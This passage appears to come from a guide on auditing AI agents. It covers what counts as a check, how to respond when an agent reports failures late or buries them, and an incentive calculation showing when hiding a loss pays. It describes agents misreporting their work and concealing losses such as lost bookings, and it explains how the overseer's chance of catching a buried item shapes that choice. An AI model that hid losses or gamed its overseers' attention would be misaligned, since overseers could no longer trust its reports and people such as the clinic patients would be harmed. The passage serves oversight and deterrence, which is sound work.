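An audit's results depend heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the rules classified 42.1% of code-editing episodes as unchecked, compared with 25.1% for the final version. Agents often tested their work by running the changed script or opening a web page, and the first version didn't count some of these checks. An auditor who accepted only formal tests would have wrongly accused agents of skipping checks.

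Such links would expose an unsupported claim that "all tests pass", but the auditor still needs the list of adverse items from the log to find losses that the agent never mentioned.

### Acting on a finding

If the audit finds that the agent reports failures late and near the bottom of its reports, the team should first deal with any harm that is still reversible and save the relevant logs and messages. A second person should then repeat the matching of failures to reports, since missing a single message could make a promptly reported failure look a week late.

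The auditor should next rule out thin reporting. If the agent treats equally important good news the same way, it is probably just poor at choosing what to include. The team can give it a template with a field for losses and audit its reports for the next few weeks. A large improvement would suggest that the agent needed clearer instructions, but wouldn't prove it, because a template also removes some opportunities to hide things. The auditor should also check whether the agent received an explicit message about each failure, since it may not have noticed some of them.

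If the pattern remains, the team can rerun the same jobs as a controlled experiment with careful and busy readers. The experiment can provide evidence of strategic reporting that past records alone can't. In the meantime, the team can have the software send reports immediately, whatever the cause of the pattern.

Penalties need care, because an agent that learns from them may learn to hide more. A penalty here could be a lower score in training or a decision to replace the agent. Hiding a loss pays when

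chance of discovery × penalty for a hidden loss < penalty for an admitted loss

Suppose the team deducts one point for an admitted loss and five for a hidden one. On a Monday with 40 reports waiting, the overseer catches about 10% of items on the last line, so hiding a loss there brings an average deduction of half a point, compared with one point for admitting it. The team could make admission the better choice by raising the penalty for hiding above ten points, but that would severely punish an innocent agent whenever the auditor mistook thin reporting for concealment. The team could instead raise the chance of discovery above 20%, or stop deducting points for prompt admissions.

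Even if the team doesn't penalize the agent for admitting the loss, it can still fix the script, restrict the agent's access to the database and score the quality of the clean-up separately from the honesty of the report. Late admissions should also earn some credit. Transluce counts a misleading claim even if the agent corrects it later, which is sensible when measuring how often agents mislead people. But if penalties followed the same rule, an agent that had already hidden the lost bookings would have no reason to mention them on Wednesday, when the clinics could still phone some of the patients.
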